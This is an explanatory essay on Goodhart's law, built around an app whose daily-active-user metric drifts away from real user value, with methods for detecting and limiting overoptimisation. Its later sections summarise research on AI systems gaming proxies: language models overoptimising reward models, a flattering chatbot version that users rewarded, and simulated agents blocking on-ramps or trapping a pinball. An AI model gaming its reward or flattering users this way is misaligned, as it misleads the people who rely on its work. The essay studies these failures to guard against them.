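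Noise can distort the comparison, because both effects usually come from the same users. Suppose chance puts a few more keen learners in the group that gets the reminder. They open the app more and report more value, so both measured effects come out too high together, and the point moves up and to the right. Over many tests, this creates a slope even if none of the changes did anything. The fitted slope is:

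w × true slope + (1 − w) × noise slope

Here w is the share of the variance in measured DAU effects that comes from real differences between the changes. The noise slope is the slope that would appear if none of the changes had any effect. A team can estimate this slope from its own records by reshuffling which users count as treated. *Evaluating for the long term* points out that such placebo tests still show strong relationships between metrics, even though they contain no true effects.

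Tripuraneni and colleagues simulate an example with a true slope of 0.2, a noise slope of 0.7 and twice as much noise variance as real variance, which gives a fitted slope of 0.53. The example is deliberately exaggerated, but in 307 real tests of a recommendation system, they found that the noise in many proxies correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term metric.

In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) show the same bias at Netflix. They plotted the effects on a short-term and a long-term metric for 96 comparisons, first with one million users in each experiment and then with 15 million. The slope was about 50% steeper with the smaller samples, although the product changes were the same.

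The bias can look like drift. If the slopes are again 0.2 and 0.7, and real effects make up a fifth of the variance among ordinary changes but nine-tenths among the largest gains, the fitted slope is 0.60 for the ordinary changes and 0.25 for the largest gains. The shares could differ this way if true effects have heavy tails. An extra daily user then seems to be worth less than half as much among the largest gains, though the true slope is 0.2 in both groups.

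Shared noise can also hide a harmful relationship. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of clicks and purchases, which tend to go together across users. Clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases, so the true slope across such changes is negative, but enough noise will make it look positive. As with the winner's curse, running more tests of the same size doesn't remove the bias (*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, 2023).

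### Removing the shared noise

One remedy is to subtract the noise. A firm can estimate how its metrics vary together across millions of users, so it knows the noise in each test quite accurately. The corrected slope is:

(measured covariance − noise covariance) / (measured variance of DAU effects − noise variance)

In the simulated example, this is (0.016 − 0.014) / (0.030 − 0.020) = 0.2, the true slope. At Netflix, the subtraction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%. Bibaut and colleagues measured the bias against their own corrected estimate from the full samples, since nobody knows the true covariance.

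The other remedy is to split each test's users into two random halves. If DAU₁ and DAU₂ are the effects on DAU in each half, and value₂ is the effect on value in the second half, the slope is:

Cov(DAU₁, value₂) / Cov(DAU₁, DAU₂)

The halves contain different people, so their noise is independent and drops out of both covariances. This also works for the largest gains if the team uses only the first half to pick them. Bibaut and colleagues describe a more thorough version that leaves out one user at a time. Unlike simple subtraction, it doesn't require the noise to be alike in every test, but it takes far more computing.

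Tripuraneni and colleagues model each test's measured effects on the metrics as true effects, drawn from one normal distribution, plus noise of a known size. They assume that old and new tests come from the same distribution, and warn that the method may fail where conditions change a lot, as they do under drift. A single normal distribution also has the same slope between proxy and goal throughout, so a team that fitted the model to all its tests together would average the drift away. To detect it, the team would have to fit the model separately to recent and older tests and compare the two slopes.

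Removing the noise doesn't always help. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) used 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando to rank 69 possible proxies for a long-term metric. Proxies whose noise was closely tied to the long-term metric's noise also tended to track the experiments' true effects on that metric, so the noise helped to identify good proxies.

Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the goal and proxy B has one of 0.8, and shared noise adds 1.0 to A's measured covariance and 0.4 to B's. A leads by 0.8 before the correction (2.0 to 1.2) and by only 0.2 after it (1.0 to 0.8), but the uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same. Ranking the two as reliably as before would therefore take sixteen times as many experiments. In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method ranked 82% of pairs correctly, compared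 with 64% for the most aggressive correction.

Someone looking for drift needs the size of the slope, not a ranking of proxies, so the correction is still worth making. But Provenzano's data also show how little a long record may contain. Only about a tenth of the variance in the measured long-term effects was real. And because a few experiments with very large effects dominated the fit, the 262 experiments were worth only about ten for a typical proxy. The calculation behind that figure is:

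(sum of d²)² / (sum of d⁴)

Here d is how far a test's effect on the proxy is from the average effect. A hundred tests with deviations of the same size count as a hundred tests. If 99 have a deviation of 1 and the other has a deviation of 10, they count as about four.

Even a precise estimate of how much the goal moves with the proxy applies only to the kinds of change used to produce it. At the industry workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term*, participants generally agreed that a relationship learned from notification tests could be badly wrong for tests of content ranking. One participant described how a team could find that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, then raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days. The team could not detect the problem from its earlier tests, because none of them had sent notifications on that schedule.

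Long tests also tend to leave out the changes that matter most for drift. Teams usually stop a test early if its effects are very large in either direction, so tests that run long enough to measure a long-term outcome rarely include large gains. A team that wants to know how the long-term outcome changes with the proxy when proxy gains are largest has to deliberately keep some of those tests running.

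### A second measure that nobody optimises

Garrabrant suggests using one proxy to choose and a second proxy, whose error is independent of the first one's, to estimate how good the choices are. If the first proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, the second is V + Y, where Y averages zero and is independent of both V and X. Choosing designs with a high U leaves the average of Y at zero, so the second proxy's average among the chosen designs is an unbiased estimate of their average value, whatever the distribution of X.

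This makes it useful against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with pestering designs, it would show average value falling from about 1.6 among designs that scored above 2 to 0.1 among those that scored above 4. If nine of a thousand designs scored above 4, and Y had a standard deviation of 1, their average would have a standard error of about 0.5. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.1 from the 3.4 the team would expect if no design pestered anyone.

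The language app could test a random sample of learners on their Spanish, or ask them a month later whether they are glad they used it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests similar measures for platforms that recommend content, including surveys, quality indicators that users choose themselves, and signals that take some thought or effort to give.

It is hard to find a second measure whose errors are independent of the proxy's. If the survey appears inside the app, only people who open the app can answer it. A reminder that drives away everyone it irritates will then get good ratings, because the remaining users don't mind it. The team should survey a random sample of everyone in the test, including those who have left. Even with a random sample, some errors affect both measures. When OpenAI tested its flattering version of ChatGPT, people seemed to like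 it and came back more often, so neither measure revealed the error in the other.

Measuring the proxy and the goal on the same people also makes the proxy look better than it is. Provenzano scored proxies by the long-term gain from the decisions they led to. The uncorrected method scored 0.562 when data from the same customers was used to make the decisions and measure the gain, but only 0.249 when the data came from different customers.

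The second measure stops being independent once the team uses it to choose designs. If the team drops every winner with a poor survey result and launches the next design that does well on both measures, the launched designs will have high values of Y as well as X, and the survey will overstate their worth. A team can reduce this problem by reviewing the average survey results for a quarter's launches instead of giving each product manager a score to beat.

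### Long holdouts

A holdout, in which the team withholds a change from some users for months, measures the change's total long-run effect. It doesn't separate the change's immediate effect from the effect of what users have learned to do in response.

Google's search-ads team wanted to know whether showing more ads teaches people to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running an A/B test for longer didn't work because the learned effect was small, and seasons and other product updates could change the immediate effect by more. They tried to adjust for those changes with statistical models and found it basically impossible, so they changed the design of the experiment.

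The experimenters first gave both groups the same treatment to check that the groups were alike. Then one group got the new version for months while the other kept the old one. Finally, both groups were treated the same again. Any difference in that last period must come from what people had learned, because nothing else distinguished the groups.

This gives no result until the test is over, so Hohnhold and colleagues added another group. Each day, they drew a fresh random sample of users who normally got the old version and gave them the new one for that day only. The fresh users and the long-exposed users saw the same version that day, so the difference in their behaviour showed how much the long-exposed users had learned so far.

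In the earlier comparison between one reminder a day and three, 39.4% of users with one reminder open the app on a given day by the sixth month, compared with 41.0% of those who have had three throughout, so three reminders still seem slightly better. But if the team takes a fresh sample of one-reminder users and sends them three for a day, about 45.1% open the app. The immediate effect of the extra reminders is therefore a gain of nearly six percentage points, and the learned effect is a loss of about four. If everyone went back to one reminder, only 36.9% of the long-exposed group would open the app, because many of them have switched notifications off.

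Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click on ads moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at a similar speed for ten different changes. A team can use such a curve to forecast the final effect. If reminders have lowered DAU by 2 points after one month and 3 points after two, the second month's loss was half the first's, and the total will approach 4. After finding strong learned effects on smartphones, Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years.

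Holdouts often confirm the results of short tests. Participants in the industry workshop thought that effects rarely change sign, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. A badge that Pinterest tested for more than a year raised DAU by 7% at first and still raised it by 2.5% later. In 200 tests at Netflix, predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the 63-day outcome 95% of the time, according to *PROXIMA*. But only 79% of the changes that looked worth launching at 14 days still did at 63.

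Comparisons of early use with later use are good evidence that short-run DAU often predicts long-run DAU, but very little evidence about value. To detect drift from value, the team has to survey the holdout group as well. It also has to keep other changes from accumulating on one side of the comparison. Such accumulation is common in company-wide holdouts and makes it hard to tell which change caused the difference.

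### Warning signs in ordinary data

Some signs of drift appear within days and need no survey. The most useful for this app is the share of DAU who open it only because of a reminder. At the start of the earlier example, with one reminder a day, 40% of users open the app and 30% would have done so anyway, so reminders account for a quarter of DAU. With three reminders a day, 46% open it, and reminders account for 35% of DAU. The team can measure these shares by withholding some reminders at random, as Instagram did with its digests.

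A rising share is a reason to look at what those people do in the app, though it doesn't prove drift. If the extra visits mostly last a few seconds and end without a lesson, DAU is probably counting people who came to clear a badge. Short visits can also be useful, such as when someone looks up a word, so comparing the app with its own past is more informative than using any fixed cut-off.

A rise in opt-outs and a gain that fades from day to day are also reasons to look closer. In a test at Microsoft's msn.com, a change to the page led people to click more on a mail button. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) attributes the extra clicks to confused users who were checking how the buttons now worked. The clicks fell as people learned what had changed, and Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them further.

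All these figures can mislead once they become targets. For example, a manager told to reduce the number of very short visits could lengthen visits by adding a ten-second animation to the opening screen.

### Inspecting the tails

A team can also check whether its largest proxy gains are larger than a normal distribution would produce. A quantile plot compares the sorted gains with the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. If the gains are normal, the points form a straight line. If the right-hand tail is heavier, the largest gains rise above the line. The team can then repeat the plot with an exponential distribution, which is the border between light and heavy tails. On this second plot, points that bend downwards suggest a light tail, and points that keep getting steeper suggest a heavy one.

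The Hill estimator puts a number on the tail. It takes the k largest gains, divides each by the next largest gain after them, and averages the natural logarithms of the results:

H = [ln(x₁ / xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ / xₖ₊₁)] / k

The tail coefficient is 1/H, and a smaller coefficient means a heavier tail. Suppose the six largest DAU gains are 2.0%, 1.2%, 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.4%. With k = 5, H is 0.81 and the coefficient is about 1.2, close to that of Bing's success rate. If the six gains were instead 0.56%, 0.50%, 0.47%, 0.44%, 0.42% and 0.40%, H would be 0.17 and the coefficient about 6.

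Five gains are far too few to rely on, because the standard error of H is roughly H divided by √k. H also depends on k, so analysts plot it for many values of k and look for a range where it is stable. When Kwa and colleagues examined a reward model's scores for 30,000 random strings, the normal plot showed a tail heavier than normal, the exponential plot had one suspicious outlier, and H was about 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated lower down. A few hundred A/B tests will often be too few to establish how heavy the tail is, since even 30,000 scores can leave that unclear.

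Small tests produce more extreme noise, so mixing tests of different sizes can make the gains look heavy-tailed when they aren't. The team should compare tests of similar size. An extreme gain looks the same on the plots whether it comes from a great success or a large error, so the plots are most useful for picking out the few changes whose value the team should measure directly.

### How many users a check needs

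A common rule for the size of an A/B test is:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the measure across users, and δ is the smallest effect that the team wants to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.)

Suppose half the app's users open it on a given day. Each user counts as 1 or 0, so the variance σ² is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. To detect a change of 0.1 percentage points (δ = 0.001), the team needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.001², or 4 million users in each group.

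If a survey of reported value measures effects in standard deviations, σ equals 1, and detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes 16 / 0.02², or 40,000, answers in each group. If only 2% of people reply, the team has to ask 2 million people in each group, and those who reply may not be typical.

| What the team wants to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| DAU rate: 50.0% to 50.1% | 4 million users |
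| Monthly opt-outs: 1.0% to 1.1% | About 160,000 users |
| Reported value: 0.05 standard deviations | 6,400 answers |
| Reported value: 0.02 standard deviations | 40,000 answers |
| Reported value: 0.01 standard deviations | 160,000 answers |

Drift is harder to detect than an effect on value because the team has to distinguish a small gain from a smaller one. If the old slope predicts a gain of 0.02 standard deviations and drift has halved that gain, the difference is only 0.01, and the check needs 160,000 answers in each group. The team can spread these answers over many tests, such as twenty large winners with 8,000 answers in each group. This gives the same precision for the winners' average gain, but not for the gain of any one winner.

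### Reading a table of results

Suppose the language-app team has randomly split the users in each of its tests into two halves. It selects the tenth of tests with the largest DAU gains in the first half, then uses the second half to measure the effects of those changes. The figures below are invented. Gains are in users per million, and value is in the equivalent number of ordinary users. The slopes and correlations are corrected for noise.

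| Tests | DAU gain, first half | DAU gain, second half | Value gain, second half | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All older tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Older tests, top tenth | 8,900 | 8,300 | 3,100 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Last year's tests, top tenth | 8,900 | 8,300 | 2,200 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the older top tenth, the DAU gain falls from 8,900 to 8,300 because the team picked tests that had been lucky in the first half. The value gain is only 3,100, which is about what a slope of 0.38 predicts for a true DAU gain of 8,300. Both shortfalls are ordinary shrinkage that the team could have calculated in advance.

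The correlation in the top tenth is only 0.35, compared with 0.61 for all the older tests. The drop is due to restriction of range. DAU effects have a standard deviation of about 2,400 in the top tenth and 4,900 overall, and the standard correction brings 0.35 back up to 0.61. The slope hasn't changed, so an extra daily user is worth as much at the top as anywhere else.

Last year's winners raised DAU by as much as the older ones, and their DAU gains shrank by as much in the second half, so a team that looked only at DAU would see no difference. But their value gain is 2,200 instead of 3,100, and their slope is 0.12. Correcting for restricted range raises their correlation only to 0.24. Neither luck in the first half nor a narrow range of scores can explain these differences, so this is drift.

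The team should check that the difference isn't due to chance. If last year's top tenth contains 100 tests, the average value gain has a standard error of about 240, not counting survey noise, so it is almost four standard errors below the predicted 3,100. The slope has a standard error of about 0.10, so it is only about two and a half standard errors below 0.38. The average is the more sensitive check here, so a team with few tests should look at it first.

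The next step is to sort the winners by type. Perhaps reminders always had a slope of about 0.1 and better lessons a slope of about 0.4, and reminders now supply nearly all the largest gains. In that case neither slope has changed, but the team has run out of easy improvements to lessons and turned to reminders. This is still drift, because the next thousand daily users will bring much less value than they would at the old average slope.

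## How hard to optimise

If a proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, the team should test as many designs as it can and launch the top scorer, because that design has the highest expected value on the goal. The team should also forecast a smaller gain than the score suggests.

That advice fails in the earlier example where 1% of designs pester users. The top scorer of 25 designs there has an expected value of 1.4 standard deviations, but the top scorer of 1,000 has only 0.3. The team could stop at 25 designs. It could also test all 1,000 and choose less greedily, cap the score, reject designs that break some other rule, or score them on more than one measure.

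### A random draw from the top

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed quantilisation, a method that chooses at random among the good options instead of taking the best one.

1. Pick a base distribution, which is a source of options that rarely does serious harm. Here it is a random draw from the 1,000 designs.
2. Rank the options by the proxy.
3. Choose a fraction q, and keep the options that make up the top q of the base distribution.
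4. Draw one of those at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

If q is 1, this copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches picking the top scorer. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a hard search might leave only bad apples to choose from.

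The method is safer because no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. According to MIRI, a draw from the top 10% therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a draw from the top 1% at most 100 times. In the example, 1% of designs pester users, so a draw from the top 10% has at most a 10% chance of picking one. The actual chance is 9.5%, because nearly all the pestering designs score high enough to be in the top 10%.

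The table gives the expected value of the launched design, in standard deviations, for a batch of 1,000.

| How the team chooses | 1% of designs pester | No design pesters |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 500 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| At random from the top 100 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| At random from the top 50 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| At random from the top 20 | 1.26 | 2.16 |
| The single top scorer | 0.3 | 2.90 |

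If the batch includes designs that pester users, a design drawn at random from the top tenth is worth almost five times as much as the top scorer. If it doesn't, the same draw gives up 46% of the value the team could have had. The fraction to draw from should be several times the pestering designs' share of the pool, since they can otherwise fill most of the places at the top.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when the method has a guarantee. Suppose the proxy never understates an option's value, and overstates it by k on average across the base distribution. Since a draw from the top q makes no option more than 1/q times as likely, it can raise the average overstatement to k/q at most:

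average V ≥ average U − k/q

If designs overstate their value by 0.1 on average, and the top tenth has an average score of 3, a design drawn at random from the top tenth is worth at least 2 on average. Taylor proved that under these assumptions no other rule has a better worst case.

The best rule changes with the assumptions about the proxy's errors. If the proxy can understate value by any amount but never overstates it by more than some fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top scorer or copying the base distribution. If the errors are unbounded in both directions, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. A rule without a guarantee can still do well, as quantilisation does in the pestering example, where the errors within each group are normally distributed and therefore unbounded.

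Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks, with recordings of human players as the base distribution. In one, a pinball game, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. On all three tasks, systems trained to maximise the proxy got high proxy scores but low true scores, and the quantilisers beat them. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, one quantiliser did clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help.

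The base distribution is the weak point in practice. If 10% of the designs pestered users, perhaps because the company paid its writers by DAU, about nine-tenths of the top tenth would be pestering designs. Ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI notes. Suppose the team launches one design a week, each from a fresh batch in which 1% of designs pester users. Over a year, the chance of launching at least one pestering design is 41% if the team picks at random and over 99% if it draws from the top tenth.

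### Caps, constraints and combined proxies

A cap removes the reward for raising the proxy above a set level. If the team counts every score above 2 as 2, about 46 of the 1,000 designs tie for first place, and a random choice among them is worth about 1.6. This is quantilisation with the cutoff set at a fixed score instead of a fixed share of the designs.

Caps also change what people try to do. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* considers teachers whose bonus depends on students' test scores. If the bonus stops growing at a pass mark, good teachers who care about learning can expect to reach it without teaching to the test, though bad teachers may still do so. The reply was that this depends on the teachers' motives, because if they all exploit the measure as far as they can, nothing limits how much of the performance is fake. For the app, capping a product team's bonus would at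 least remove its reason to go from two reminders a day to six once it has met its target.

A constraint rejects options that fail on some other measure. Suppose the team drops every design that raises opt-outs by more than a set amount, and this removes 80% of the pestering designs and 5% of the rest. About two pestering designs remain in the batch, and one of them usually still scores highest, so the top scorer's expected value rises only from 0.3 to about 0.6. A random draw from the top tenth of the remaining designs has an expected value of 1.54, close to the 1.57 it would have if no design pestered anyone. The constraint is much more useful with mild selection than with hard selection, because hard selection tends to pick the bad designs that the constraint missed.

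Combining proxies helps most when their errors are unrelated. In the normal model, if the team averages DAU with a second measure whose error is equally large but independent, it should expect 0.53 of a score to be value, up from 0.36 with DAU alone.

An average gives much less protection against rare, enormous errors. Suppose the team also surveys users about all 1,000 designs, with a survey error of 1 standard deviation that pestering doesn't affect. If the team picks the design with the highest average of the two scores, a pestering design still wins almost every time, and the winner's expected value is about 0.6. If it judges each design by the lower of its two scores, the winner's expected value is about 2.7, because a design must do well on both measures to win. The drawback is the cost of surveying users about 1,000 designs.

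AI developers use the same idea when they train several reward models and distrust answers the models disagree on. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as one practical way to reduce the harm from optimising too hard. Ensembles can't help with an error that all the measures share, as happened with the flattering version of ChatGPT.

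### Measured curves of overoptimisation

Researchers have measured a rise and fall in language models similar to the one in the invented pestering example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the quality of a model's answers changes as optimisation against a reward model gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its score, which they called the gold reward, was the goal. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers and used them as proxies.

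They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, much as the app team picks one of a hundred notification designs. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to raise the proxy score. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, the gold reward followed these curves:

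best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

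Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a proxy may have learned to reward longer answers, and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain the fall, because the gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy. They interpret the regressional effect as the gap between the early slopes of the proxy score and the gold reward.

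Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early. It made the gold reward level off sooner, but didn't raise it at any given distance from the original model.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the pattern has held across training methods and model sizes, and that retraining the proxy on fresh human feedback slows the decline, with smaller gains each time. This fits a calculation by Gao and colleagues. They found that splitting the optimisation into k rounds and retraining the proxy between them adds βd log(k) to the gold reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The app team's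 equivalent is to check for drift after each round of launches.

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall as optimisation gets stronger. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Wahi also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

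More recent work asks how far one can optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement that grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation can't add much and may do harm. The limit on what optimisation can gain grows as √(log M), so raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases it by only 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the highest gold reward closely fitted a √(log M) curve. For the smallest proxy, a log M curve fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

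The best point to stop optimising depends on how wrong the proxy might be. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran 30,400 small simulations and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. In their explanation, training first moves straight towards a higher proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the two point in roughly similar directions. When training reaches the limits of what is possible in that environment, it turns to follow them, and the new direction may lower the true reward. They propose stopping when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below a threshold, which depends on the largest angle the designer thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. In their tests this rule prevented every fall, but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is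 guaranteed to work only if the real angle is no larger than the designer assumed.

### Staying close to a reference behaviour

A limit on change can be based on a correlation instead of an angle. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true goal under some reference behaviour, such as what people or an existing system already do. Optimisation has failed if its result serves the goal less well than that behaviour.

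Earlier definitions did not reliably separate a failed proxy from something that was never a proxy. Maximising the opposite of a goal does harm, but the opposite is not a reasonable proxy. One stricter definition allowed only proxies equivalent to the goal, and another required that the proxy never differ from the goal by more than a fixed amount. Real proxies often fail both tests. For example, average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally and hardly ever block on-ramps. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited.

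Let r be the correlation under the reference behaviour, and measure gains relative to that behaviour, in standard deviations. Then:

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · (gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. It is calculated by dividing each action's probability under the new behaviour by its probability under the reference, averaging these ratios over actions sampled from the new behaviour, and subtracting 1.

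1. Put U and V in standard deviations from their reference averages, and look at the remainder U − rV. Under the reference behaviour, it averages zero and has a variance of 1 − r².
2. Changing the behaviour changes the probability of each outcome. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ².
3. The gain in U therefore exceeds r times the gain in V by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the formula.

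The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, so it also covers heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on the goal.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the guarantee with a small example in which a language model gives one of three answers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
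| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, but appeals to the proxy | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88, yet a maximiser always gives the bad answer. This makes the bad answer 50 times as likely as before, so χ² is 49. By the formula, quality could fall by up to 2.4 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 2.2. A random draw from the top half by proxy gives the good answer 96% of the time and the bad one 4% of the time. In that case χ² is 0.96, and the formula guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.58 standard deviations. It actually rises by 0.88.

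Quantilisation fits this framework because a draw from the top q has a χ² of at most 1/q − 1. The resulting guarantee can be very loose, though. For the top tenth of the designs in the pestering example, the guarantee is only that the average value is no more than 0.9 standard deviations below that of a random design, while the actual average is 1.45 above. Even when the proxy's scores are normally distributed, the formula guarantees that the top tenth beats a random design on average only if the correlation exceeds about 0.81.

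Developers of language models usually limit KL divergence, which penalises rare actions less heavily than chi-squared divergence does. Making an action 1,000 times more likely contributes log(1,000), or 6.9, to the KL average but 999 to the chi-squared one. Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing the situations a system ends up in, not just its choices in each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

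Limiting optimisation of the proxy worked well in simulations. In the traffic task, where scores closer to zero are better, the reference behaviour scored −2.28, unlimited optimisation of the proxy −57.38, and the best chi-squared limit −1.15. Training directly on the true goal scored −0.93, so the best limit achieved most of the possible improvement. But it was chosen by comparing the results of different strengths, and a team that can't measure its goal would have to choose the strength without seeing those results.

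For the app, the reference behaviour would be the notifications it already sends. If it has never sent ten reminders a day, even a strong past correlation between DAU and value does not guarantee that the two would stay correlated at that rate.

### The cost of restraint

All these methods can sacrifice real improvements. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that weaker optimisation "would incur a significant performance cost" and doesn't expect it to be an efficient way to make AI systems safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that quantilisation needs a lot of computing for the advantage it brings, because a system has to generate many options and use one that isn't the best.

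The objection is right about benign errors, as the 46% loss in the notification example shows. A team that isn't sure which case it is in can compare the options by expected value. If the batch contains pestering designs, a random choice from the top 50 is worth 1.56 and the top scorer is worth 0.3. If it doesn't, the values are 1.84 and 2.90. The random choice is therefore better on average only if the team thinks the chance of pestering designs is above about 46%. If those designs are also worth one unit less to users than the others, the threshold falls to about a third. A team with good evidence that its errors are benign should optimise hard, and a vague worry about Goodhart's law isn't a good enough reason to stop.

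But past the peak, optimising harder raises the proxy and lowers the goal, so holding back there loses nothing the team wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove an extreme version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed and imperfect objective tends to produce catastrophic outcomes, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces something valuable. Finding the right amount in practice is much harder than proving that it exists.

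I think the most useful way to limit the loss is to shortlist perhaps 50 designs by daily active users and then measure their value directly. This can recover much of the value that picking at random would lose.

Rivals are a harder problem because a competitor that sends three reminders a day may report more daily users than a team that sends one, and investors will see that figure long before anyone measures what users have learned. Sometimes sending more reminders raises the figure only temporarily, as in Facebook's year-long experiment, and a patient company can accept a few bad quarters.

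Patience doesn't help if people keep making the extra visits even though they are worthless, because the competitor's lead in DAU then lasts. A company that holds back would lose users and revenue unless something also restrained its rivals, such as a limit on notifications set by phone makers.
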